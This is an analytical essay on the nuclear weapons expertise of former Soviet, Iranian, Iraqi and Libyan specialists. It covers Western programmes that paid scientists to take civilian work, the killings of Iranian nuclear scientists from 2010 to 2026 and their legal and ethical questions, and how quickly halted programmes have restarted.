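Programmes to move weapons scientists into other work began out of concern that they had too little to do. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by the American security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. Western governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

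In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. A sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the centres chose and paid people. Each team of scientists sent a proposal through its institute to its own government, which certified the members' weapons experience. American reviewers wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. They rejected work with military uses, such as a rocket that could launch several satellites, because the same technology could carry several warheads. The centres paid senior scientists about $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, into their personal bank accounts, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day.

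In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on projects that the United States funded through the centres. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, and some for only a few days. Four and a half months of this work paid about $2,000, roughly twice what an average Russian earned in a year. The money could therefore remove a strong reason to leave, but most of the scientists still had more than half the year free, and auditors had no right to ask what they did with that time.

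The centres also depended on the host governments. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so Washington could not reach their staff through the centres. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

From 1994, the US Department of Energy ran its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American companies in the hope of creating permanent civilian jobs. A GAO audit found that 51 per cent of the money allocated up to June 1998 had stayed within the department, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

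A later audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), looked at whom the programme was paying. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists. Auditors found complete payment records for 97 projects covering 6,453 people, 54 per cent of whom had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group received about $10 million of the $25 million paid out. The percentage depends on what participants declared, and some may have left out weapons experience, since three American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask about it. But 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

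The department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term private jobs. Almost a third of them were part-time, and the department relied on companies and institutes to report the numbers honestly. One institute credited with 350 jobs told the auditors it had employed only 160 people.

GAO interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 of them said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO saw this as contrary to the programme's purpose. Senior officials at the Livermore laboratory defended funding younger staff, arguing that weapons expertise can pass from one generation to the next. But MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge dies out when its holders train no successors. If so, the programme was helping weapons institutes keep those successors.

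It may also have helped institutes that were working for Iran. Some recipients of the money also supplied technology and expertise for the power reactor Russia was building at Bushehr. This led some members of Congress to ask whether the United States was indirectly aiding Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*.

Few Russian scientists seem to have sold their skills. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) found that few had given away secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Schweitzer had been the ISTC's first executive director, but Carrigan, who thought the programmes had progressed slowly, agreed that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. Many scientists emigrated to the West instead.

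It's hard to credit the grants with the low number of emigrants. GAO estimated that there were 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists, so between 9 and 22 per cent of them were on American projects in 2000. The European Union and Japan paid others, but many had no grant in any given year and still didn't go to Iran or North Korea. GAO told Congress in November 2001 that the programmes had difficulty showing conclusively that they were preventing the spread of weapons knowledge. The number of emigrants is also an incomplete measure of success. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do great damage, and that scientists can pass on information while travelling or over the internet.

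### What Russian scientists told a survey

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) has the best data on whether the grants changed scientists' willingness to work in such countries. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

Half of the sample had received a Western grant, and 12 per cent of these scientists would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. A conference paper from the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that grants from Russian sources made no such difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

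The grants were not given at random, however. Western reviewers chose the recipients, and scientists good enough to win a grant may also have had better prospects at home or in the West. Russian grants had no effect, which counts against this objection because they too should have gone to successful scientists. But scientists with Western contacts may have been less interested in working for Iran even before they received any money. The fairest comparison would be with scientists who applied for a Western grant and were refused. They made up only 12 per cent of the sample, about 72 people, and Ball's figure of 25 per cent combines them with scientists who never applied.

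There are other reasons to treat the result with caution. Scientists could say they would consider a job in Iran without having to act on it, and clearly fewer than a fifth of Russia's scientists went. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the places where most nuclear weapons specialists worked. The State Department paid for the survey with money from the programme that the survey was meant to evaluate.

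The survey is still relevant to the dispute over younger staff. Older scientists were less likely to consider a move, while those with weapons research experience were as likely as others to do so. A second paper, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists more often held individualistic views about their responsibility to society. GAO wanted the money to go to the people who knew the most, but the survey suggests that those most willing to leave were younger and probably knew less. A programme with limited funds had to choose between the two groups.

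### Iraq and Libya

In 2004 the Department of Energy extended its payments to scientists in Iraq and Libya, where the weapons programmes had ended. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million on its Iraqi work and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as exposure to radon gas and wheat that tolerates salty soil. The projects had to be short because of the fighting in Iraq, and officials at the American laboratory in charge of most of them said few had any commercial future.

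Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear programme. The US Department of Energy estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had relevant knowledge, but the Libyan government said it would go on paying them. The department therefore concentrated on buildings, and helped scientists at Tajura, the former nuclear research centre, move into desalination and water chemistry. By May 2007 it had spent about $934,000, of which $24,000 was spent in Libya and the rest went to management and oversight at American laboratories.

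Neither case shows whether redirecting scientists slows a restart, because neither government tried to resume its programme. Libya had also given up its centrifuges before it had much experience of running them.

### Where the knowledge ends up

Sanctions and payments to change work do not remove what a specialist already knows. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, writes that the Soviet programmes aimed to give scientists another use for their expertise, never to make them forget it. Sanctions can keep specialists from using their knowledge when a workshop runs out of parts, but only until the country finds another supplier. A teaching ban does not affect what current staff know, and can remove knowledge only in the long run, if the country fails to train successors at home.

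Redirection is supposed to move knowledge into civilian work, and 61 per cent of the Russians surveyed agreed that Western money had encouraged more work with non-military uses. But most grants paid for only part of the year. Under the model of organisational forgetting, a scientist who spent four and a half months a year on an ISTC project, and the rest on weapons work, would still have kept more than 60 per cent of his know-how. It is not known how many scientists divided their time this way. The clean-up work proposed for Yongbyon would have left less time for weapons work, because it could have occupied the staff all year.

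A country loses knowledge fastest when its specialists emigrate. Travel bans and visa refusals make that harder, so a listed Iranian physicist who wanted a job in Germany would probably have to stay at home. Paying scientists to change work could also keep them in the country. Officials at the Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the money helped them keep scientists who might otherwise have gone to the United States or Western Europe. That did no harm when the aim was to keep those scientists away from Iran and North Korea, but in a country whose own programme was frozen, similar payments would help to keep the workforce together for a restart.

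## The killing of Iranian scientists and its effect

Since 2010, attackers have been killing Iran's nuclear scientists. Unlike sanctions and research grants, these killings remove people who have the know-how. Most observers blame Israel for the early attacks, which it did not acknowledge at the time. In June 2025 Israel killed eleven more scientists and immediately claimed responsibility. Few of the victims had worked in the enrichment plants. Most specialized in turning enriched uranium into a bomb, so their deaths affect that stage of the work rather than enrichment at Natanz and Fordow.

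### Who died and what they worked on

| Date | Victims | Their work | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Physicist in the pre-2003 weapons programme | Motorcycle bomb |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Physicist in the same programme | Bomb on his car |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer, reportedly in weapons research | Gunmen |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Purchasing manager at the Natanz enrichment plant | Magnetic bomb on his car |
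| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the weapons programme, then of SPND | Remote-controlled machine gun |
| June 2025 | Eleven men on Israel's list | Mostly weapons research, with some reactor physics | Strikes, mostly on their homes |
| From late February 2026 | Hossein Jabal Amelian, Ali Fouladvand, Mohammad Reza Kia and others | SPND's chairman, its research chief and a young nuclear engineer | Air strikes |

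Counts of the deaths before 2025 vary. Wikipedia's *Assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists* lists the five in the table. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) counts six, probably including Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist at the Isfahan uranium plant who died in unexplained circumstances in 2007. Sara Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, in Al Majalla, gives five killed between 2010 and 2012 alone, but seems to include Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bomb on the day that Shahriari died.

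The June 2025 attack was code-named Operation Narnia. According to Padovan, Israel struck the scientists' homes simultaneously so that none could warn the others. Nine died in the opening wave on 13 June, and Israel had listed eleven dead by the time the war ended on 24 June.

Iranian media named eight more, bringing the total to 19, which many reports give as "almost 20". The Institute's analysts found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND, the defence research body, or for the Amad Plan, the weapons programme Iran stopped in 2003. One was Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer whose husband, Asghar Hashemitabar, was on Israel's list. Another, an artificial intelligence researcher, reportedly died after a building across the street exploded. The analysts could not establish the identity of a third. A fourth, Ali Bekai Karimi, has almost the same name as Ali Bakouei Katrimi on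 Israel's list, so he may be the same person counted twice. Eleven is the better figure for scientists Israel meant to kill, because the higher figure includes some who probably died because they were nearby.

Nine of the eleven had worked in the Amad Plan, and all had worked for SPND or had ties to it. Six were experts in explosives, and at least three in computer simulation relevant to weapons. Two, Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, had published together on centrifuge theory, but they were mainly reactor physicists at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Abbasi-Davani had headed the Atomic Energy Organisation from 2011 to 2013, and Amir Hossein Feghhi had been its deputy head. There is no published evidence that any of the eleven ran cascades or made rotors as their job.

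The evidence for their weapons work is uneven. Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 place Abbasi-Davani, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi and several others at the Amad Plan's meetings. For Minouchehr and Zolfaghari, the claim that they did calculations for a bomb comes from unnamed government officials, through a think tank that had opposed the 2015 nuclear deal. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organisation, said in *Strike on Iran* (2026), a documentary from the American series Frontline, that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. Ten of them did hold university posts, but several of those ten had worked at SPND at the same time.

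The war that began in late February 2026 widened the range of victims. Salem and Shalev report in *Before winding down the war* that the first strikes killed Jabal Amelian, whom they call SPND's chairman. The State Department had identified Reza Mozaffarinia as SPND's new director in October 2025, so the post may have changed hands. A strike in late March killed Fouladvand and eight other people. A few days earlier, mourners had buried Kia, who had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017. Little about him is public except a few research papers. There is no reliable count of the scientists killed in this war.

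### Knowledge that few people held

Killing scientists could slow a programme by destroying knowledge that nobody else has. The Institute's analysts argue that because the programme was so secret, probably only a few people knew the latest work and how the parts were meant to fit together. The eleven men killed had an average age of 60, and six had been senior managers at SPND. Their successors would need experience of running such a project as well as knowledge of physics.

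Dino Garner, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* that Israeli intelligence concluded years ago that "possibly fewer than forty" people had the integrated knowledge needed to make a weapon. He cites no document or official for the figure, and later in the article he says that perhaps a dozen people had the knowledge. If forty were right, the strikes of June 2025 would have killed more than a quarter of the group.

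A larger, better-sourced figure comes from an Israeli officer who helped plan the operation. He told Frontline that his team had mapped roughly 100 scientists and then chosen the most valuable targets. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final list had about a dozen names. Both numbers reflect judgements about the scientists' importance, and neither shows how many people could carry on the work.

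Garner also writes that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead men's knowledge survived in writing. The documents from 2018 seem to contradict this. They include notes of meetings in August and September 2003, when the Amad Plan's leaders were deciding how to shrink and hide the programme. Tehranchi told his colleagues that they had to document everything they had done. Alimohammadi wanted them to gather the scientific records and "not lose quality staff". Padovan puts the archive that Israel took at 110,000 documents. In June 2025 Israel destroyed a copy that the Institute's analysts think was in SPND's basement, but Iran may have others.

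Those records mostly cover work done more than twenty years ago, and they would not contain the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. But the men who died had also taught. According to the Institute's analysts, Abbasi-Davani wanted universities linked to the Revolutionary Guards to teach relevant subjects openly, so that the secret programme could recruit from them when it needed to. He and Tehranchi supervised dozens of theses between them. In April 2025, two months before his death, Abbasi-Davani said that nuclear knowledge in Iran was spread across its universities and research institutes. A former student who learned to measure neutrons has not learned to design a weapon, but he already has some of the knowledge he would need.

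The scientists who were killed had not finished a bomb. Iran has never tested one, so no one there has the experience of American or Russian designers, and the know-how Iran lost came from an incomplete project. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB quoted Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear issues, as expecting the next generation of doctoral students to work it out eventually.

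Two estimates give a rough idea of the size of the loss. Before June 2025 the CIA thought SPND's researchers could produce a crude bomb in about six months from uranium Iran had already enriched, according to Mekhennet and colleagues. In April 2026 Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran could produce a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped and Iran's leaders wanted one. The difference is between six and eighteen months. Some of it must come from bombed buildings and buried uranium, and some perhaps from different people making the estimates. Garner thinks the deaths affect the route to a crude bomb least.

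### Universities and suppliers as targets

Israel has also attacked the places that produce and store know-how. Padovan reports that it struck Shahid Beheshti University and Imam Hossein University in June 2025. In 2026 it hit specific university departments. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target", including scientists, the people who might replace those killed, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories and the factories that make parts for the laboratories. Israel also bombed steel plants outside the military industry because they might help Iran rebuild later.

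Bombing a component factory probably does more harm to an enrichment programme than killing a professor of physics. Rotor makers lose the machines they need to practise their skill, and workers without wages may leave for other jobs. But if the building is empty when it is attacked, the skilled workers survive and can start again within months, as the Karaj machinists did in 2021. Recovery from strikes on suppliers across the country would take longer because there would be fewer workshops to move to, though nobody outside Iran seems to know how many are left.

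Strikes on universities work more slowly, and only if the country fails to appoint new teachers. Padovan applies to Iran MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, and concludes that Israel has set the country back by years but has not caused the complete break between generations that the argument requires.

### Fear among successors

The June 2025 killings were also meant to deter recruits. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informers. The Institute's analysts think any Iranian who now considers joining a secret programme will know that he is risking his life, and perhaps his family's, and that a colleague could betray him. They think this makes the campaign different from the earlier, isolated attacks, from which Iran recovered.

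The careers of the men on Israel's list suggest that the earlier attacks frightened off few of the people closest to them. Abbasi-Davani took charge of the Atomic Energy Organisation months after a bomb nearly killed him. Shortly before his death, he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. Minouchehr, Zolfaghari and Feghhi had published research with Shahriari and were still in the field when Israel killed them, almost fifteen years after his death.

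These men were veterans with established careers. A 25-year-old physicist who could work for an oil company may react differently, but Iran doesn't publish how many graduates turn down defence work. Officials' accounts of the losses depend on their aims. One told the news agency Tasnim that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. Tehran Times' *Iran vows to continue Fakhrizadeh's legacy* (2026) carries a Defence Ministry statement that his killing had strengthened the resolve of Iran's scientists. But the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, admitted that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill.

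Recruitment at SPND clearly did not collapse after Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020. From 2023 the CIA gathered intelligence that SPND's researchers were looking for faster ways to build a bomb in case Khamenei lifted his ban on nuclear weapons. The threat of assassination may deter more recruits now that Israel has shown it can kill a dozen people in a night.

Garner proposes to use the scientists' fear by offering survivors a way out, and cites the programmes that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. He at least recognises that frightened specialists need somewhere to go, whereas the American officials who sanctioned SPND's staff in 2019 offered almost no way off their list. But Iran's security services will be watching the same people. Nuclear specialists who flee might also sell what they know. WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise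 reaching black market* (2026) quotes Kelsey Davenport, who considers the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market low for now. Other experts in the article worry that a collapsing state could lose control of materials and knowledge.

### Time lost to protection

Scientists who expect an attack work more slowly. Padovan reports that after June 2025 Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to secure villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities. According to Garner, Israel later struck a compound near Tehran where scientists had reportedly moved their weapons work, so any survivors would have had to move again.

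The security measures disrupt work beyond the days spent packing. Guards will want to keep senior scientists apart, away from their students and off the telephone, so hiding a specialist from Israel also separates him from the people who should be learning from him. This is an inference from how tacit knowledge spreads, and no one has published an estimate of the working time that Iran's scientists have lost.

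Before June 2025 the scientists took precautions but apparently thought they were safe at home, because earlier attackers had struck while their victims were driving to work. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who headed an SPND group that worked on explosives, was out when Israel bombed his Tehran home on 13 June, killing his 17-year-old son. Israel killed Seddighi Saber eleven days later at a relative's house in the north, where he had gone to mourn.

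### What earlier campaigns suggest

Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025) describes the broadest evidence, assembled by the university's political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark. Their data cover nearly 100 incidents from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep another state from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, against nine national programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and scientists who worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been targeted most often since 1950.

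Killing scientists may delay a nuclear programme, but it is unlikely to end one and may strengthen a government's wish for nuclear weapons. Thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. Attacks can also turn the dead into martyrs and rally the public behind the government.

Their article summarises research for a book and gives no estimate of how long the delays lasted. The definition also groups very different events. In 1945, with Germany about to lose the war, American and Soviet forces raced to capture its scientists, partly to use their skills. In 1980 Israel allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer whose company was helping Iraq, as a warning to other Europeans. Neither case is much evidence about the effect of killing a weapons programme's managers. States also tend to attack scientists when a programme worries them most, so the programmes in the data were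 probably among the hardest to stop.

NDISC's *Targeting the Talent* summarises an earlier talk in which Whitlark counted 48 cases. She said that 48 killings is not many if the strategy works, but a lot if it doesn't.

William Tobey, a former American nuclear non-proliferation official, had reached a similar conclusion before most of the Iranian deaths. In *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, Tobey (2012) called the advantages of such attacks "modest at best". He thought they might delay a weapons programme and let the attacker deny involvement, but they also risked provoking retaliation, reducing the chance of a diplomatic settlement, and making international inspectors' work harder. He saw the attacks as acts of desperation by governments that believe they have no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence.

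Some of what Tobey warned about soon happened. In February 2012 bombs targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia, and Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. It is less clear whether the killings affected inspectors' access to specialists. In late 2011 Iran told the IAEA that its inspectors could not question Hashemitabar, the explosives specialist who later appeared on Israel's list. Iran had reason to hide its specialists by then, but it had already refused interviews with Fakhrizadeh for years.

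The best evidence of a political backlash is the law on 20 per cent enrichment that Iran's parliament passed in December 2020, days after the death of Fakhrizadeh, who had run the country's weapons research. The law also ordered the government to end the extra inspections provided for in the 2015 deal unless sanctions were lifted. The government ended them in February 2021, and the IAEA lost its view of the centrifuge workshops. Deputies had been considering the bill before the killing, and Rouhani's government opposed it. The attack probably didn't create the majority for the bill, but it made the bill much harder to resist.

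### The pace of the programme

If the killings slowed Iran down, the programme ought to have moved more slowly after each wave than before it.

| Wave | Before | After | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Under 9,000 centrifuges installed | About 19,000 by late 2013 | A computer worm and tighter sanctions |
| November 2020 | Enrichment to under 5 per cent | Enrichment to 60 per cent within five months | The new law, and sabotage at Natanz |
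| June 2025 | Over 19,000 centrifuges at Natanz | No known enrichment | Heavy bombing of the plants |

The programme sped up after the first two waves, which seems to support Jordan and Whitlark. Judged by the number of centrifuges Iran installed, the assassinations had done very little. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran still doubled the number it had installed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* lists more than 18,400 in the underground hall and about 700 in the pilot plant by June 2025.

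But centrifuge counts reveal little about the effect of most of these deaths. Of the five people killed before 2025, only Ahmadi Roshan clearly worked in enrichment, and he managed purchases. The others had mostly worked on weapons, where nobody outside Iran can measure progress as inspectors do by counting centrifuges. If the weapons programme had stopped in 2003, as American intelligence agencies believed, killing its veterans could only lengthen the time a future programme would need, and outsiders would not see that delay unless Iran tried to build a bomb.

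The comparison after June 2025 is also a poor test of the killings' effect. Frontline's reporters found no large-scale rebuilding at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan before the war of 2026, but the killings may not explain this. The plants lay in ruins, the United States had threatened to bomb them again if enrichment resumed, and most of the staff who would have rebuilt them were not among those killed. In the same months, Iran rebuilt the exteriors of nearly all its bombed missile factories, although Israel had killed the commanders of its missile force. That suggests that Iran could replace leaders quickly where it had decided to continue, and that it may have chosen not to rebuild the nuclear sites.

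Iran's leaders could also speed up or slow down their scientists' work by changing policy. The jump to 60 per cent enrichment came after the United States left the nuclear deal and Iran's parliament changed the law, and no one knows how fast the programme would have grown if Fakhrizadeh had lived. Basic facts about the programme have been missing since June 2025. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it had lost track of Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *Iran Has Technology That Makes a Nuclear Bomb Look Like 'a Joke'*.

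In the same month, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called it an "inevitable necessity" to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Croatian broadcaster N1 reports in *Sin ubijenog iranskog znanstvenika*. Officials stressed they had made no final decision. The Assembly's statement fits Jordan and Whitlark's warning that attacks can make a government want a bomb more. But by then Iran had also been through two wars and lost its supreme leader, so the killing of scientists can explain only part of the Assembly's position.

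### Law, ethics and the families

The laws of war protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in fighting. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, classed Hashemitabar as a civilian because no local source said he had taken part. Some of the eleven may not qualify for this protection. Press reports describe Seddighi Saber as a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards, and members of the armed forces are lawful targets in a war. The five who died between 2010 and 2020 were attacked outside open war, when ordinary laws against murder apply.

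Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, replied that Israel had targeted the men for their "active, personal involvement in building a nuclear weapon", not for being scientists. Neither the CIA nor Israel's spy service, the Mossad, believed that Iran had begun to build one, though Israeli analysts feared that they might not detect the start in time. Zarka's argument therefore rests on what the men were preparing and might later do. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance generally treats weapons research as too far removed from combat to count as direct participation, though it notes that some experts had doubts about exceptional cases, such as the nuclear weapons specialists of the Second World War.

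In *Assassination*, the political theorist Tamar Meisels accepts that scientists are legally civilians and that there are powerful moral arguments against assassination. She also notes that some modern theories of just war extend part of a soldier's liability to civilians responsible for an unjust threat, such as weapons makers. On that view, much depends on whether the scientist was working on a bomb and whether the bomb would have been an unjust threat. Both are harder to establish for a reactor physicist accused by unnamed officials than for someone named in the weapons programme's minutes.

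No such argument applies to the neighbours and children killed in the strikes. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists, and The Jerusalem Post reports all 71 as deaths. Ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby, died in the apartment block where Tehranchi lived. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below him, told Frontline that he had lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. The strike that killed Seddighi Saber also killed 15 civilians, four of them minors, according to The Washington Post. Haaretz (2025) gave an earlier figure of nine dead and 33 injured, from a local official.

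Israeli officers say they did everything possible to limit these deaths and used precise weapons against only the most important targets. But they chose to strike apartment buildings at night to kill all the men at once, which made deaths among relatives and neighbours predictable. The Institute's analysts also expect the danger to scientists' families to help deter recruits. If so, some of the strikes' effect comes from harm that Israel says it tried to avoid.

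Garner concedes that other states will cite these killings to justify attacks on American and Israeli scientists. He replies that this concerns the operation's future consequences, not what to do now that it has happened. A government deciding whether to kill the next scientist still has to weigh those consequences. Tobey doubted that they would carry much weight, because he expected a state that believes its survival is at stake to set aside its legal and moral scruples.

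## How much of the restart speed the people explain

If skilled staff set the speed of a restart, governments that kept their staff should have restarted faster than those that lost them. To test this, the table covers the restarts in North Korea and Iran and three cases with no known restart. Iraq kept its specialists together after the Gulf War of 1991 but had lost its plants. Libya had bought centrifuges before it gave up its programme in 2003 but had few people trained to use them. Iran's plants have been wrecked since June 2025, though most of its staff survived.

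| Case | People kept | Plant standing | Material available | Decision taken | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, reactor, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes, fresh fuel in store | December 2002 | Under 3 months |
| North Korea, reprocessing, 2009 | Yes | Mostly, with some parts removed | Yes, used fuel | April 2009 | Under 2 weeks |
| North Korea, reactor, 2013 | Yes | Partly, without its cooling tower | Not at first | Announced April 2013 | Under 5 months |
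| Iran, uranium conversion, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | August 2005 | 1 week |
| Iran, enrichment, 2006 | Yes | Yes, but damaged | Yes | January 2006 | 1 month to first tests, 3 to a full cascade |
| Iran, Fordow, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | November 2019 | Within a week |
| Iran, 20 per cent enrichment, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | December 2020 | About a month |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Mostly | No | Only unenriched or slightly enriched uranium | No | Never |
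| Libya, to 2003 | Few to keep | Never finished | Some | Gave up in December 2003 | Never enriched uranium |
| Iran since June 2025 | Mostly | No | Yes, but mostly buried | Unknown | None known after 17 months |

The times run to first output or the first signs of it, because few dates are available for full production.

All seven restarts had retained staff, so retention can't explain why some took a few days and one took almost five months. The longest delay came where the plant had lost its cooling tower and the crews had run out of fuel. Counted from 2009, when North Korea abandoned its agreement, that delay was over four years. The crews may still have been indispensable every time. Testing that would require a case where a government dismissed its crew, kept the plant in working order and then restarted it, and the table has none. The Palisades power reactor in Michigan comes closest,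 but more than a third of its workers had stayed.

### Iraq's specialists after 1991

The best evidence on Iraq comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991, contrary to what American intelligence agencies had claimed before the war.

Iraq's programme had several thousand staff when it ended. Bombing wrecked most of its main plants, and inspectors destroyed a planned weapons site in 1992 and had the country's highly enriched reactor fuel removed. The bombers never found the centrifuge research centre at Rashidiya, but its engineers had only run a single machine on a test stand.

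In March 1992 the government dissolved the weapons project. Husayn Kamil, who ran military industry, spread its staff among state companies, often moving whole groups at once. One scientist said the aim was to keep researchers together for a future programme. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish whether that was the general intention or the government was simply sending engineers where it needed them. Some of the work preserved skills. Chemists at the Ibn Sina company purified acid and separated rare metals by methods similar to those used for uranium.

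The government also stopped former weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, raised their pay in the late 1990s, and set up joint projects with universities to train successors. Iraq did much of what might be expected to preserve know-how, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that "the intellectual capital decayed".

One reason was that most of the work had little to do with enrichment. Engineers spent years repairing the country's infrastructure, and the economy declined. A former scientist at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission said conditions there were so poor that many left in 1999 before Saddam Hussein intervened. Promotion also moved people who stayed into jobs where they no longer did technical work. The Iraq Survey Group lists the later posts of twenty senior specialists, and by the late 1990s nine of them were directors general of state companies or research centres.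 Faris al-Samarra'i, who had worked on centrifuges, ran a company that made copper and brass products.

The finding that the scientists' skills decayed is a judgement, since nobody measured those skills. Much of it rests on interviews held after the invasion, when Iraqi officials had reason to play down what they could do. Sanctions were also weakening the universities and depriving laboratories of equipment. According to the Arms Control Association, Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told Congress that sanctions had eroded Iraq's ability both to make nuclear weapons and to keep the people it needed.

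Several senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the programme once sanctions ended, but investigators found no order to do so. Iraq therefore shows that a government can keep its specialists for twelve years without restarting, but not how long a restart would have taken. The centrifuge staff had never run a production plant, so they had little production skill to lose. The Iraq Survey Group thought the staff would have had to redevelop and test the manufacturing process, build thousands of machines and learn to run them.

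Iraq had lost a plant before, when Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. By January 1982 the government had set up an office to study uranium enrichment and staffed it largely from the Atomic Energy Commission. But by early 1991 these specialists had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium, partly because the government took few serious steps until the late 1980s.

### Libya's unused centrifuges

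Libya had the equipment but not enough people. In the late 1990s it bought about 20 finished centrifuges, and parts for around 200 more, from A. Q. Khan's network, and it later ordered thousands of a more advanced type. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors learned that Libyan technicians had completed one small test cascade of nine machines. Libya said it had never put uranium into the cascade.

The United States estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had relevant knowledge, compared with Iraq's several thousand staff, and few of the 200 can have had experience with centrifuges. But the network had not delivered everything Libya ordered, sanctions had cut the country off from many suppliers, and the government's interest in a bomb seems to have varied over the years. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to a lack of trained people. Libya's case still shows that stored centrifuges don't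 guarantee a quick start. Iran's stored machines were useful in 2019 because Iran had operators who had run that type for years.

### Iran since June 2025

According to *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the strikes of June 2025 probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that Iran was running at Natanz and Fordow. The strikes also damaged many of the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges and destroyed the plant that made the gas for them. About 4,000 other centrifuges were not running, which made them less vulnerable to the blasts, and Iran may be able to salvage some. The scientists Israel killed were a small part of a workforce that had run two enrichment plants and a network of workshops.

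Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war that began on 28 February 2026 caused more damage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حرب إيران... هل أوقفت البرنامج النووي أم أبطأته فقط؟* adds that attacks in March damaged the entrances to the underground hall at Natanz, and that rubble still blocked all four entrances to Fordow in mid-May. Construction has continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeper site near Natanz, but experts think it is not yet operating.

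Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent seems to have survived. The IAEA put the stock at about 440 kilograms. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, which they watch continuously.

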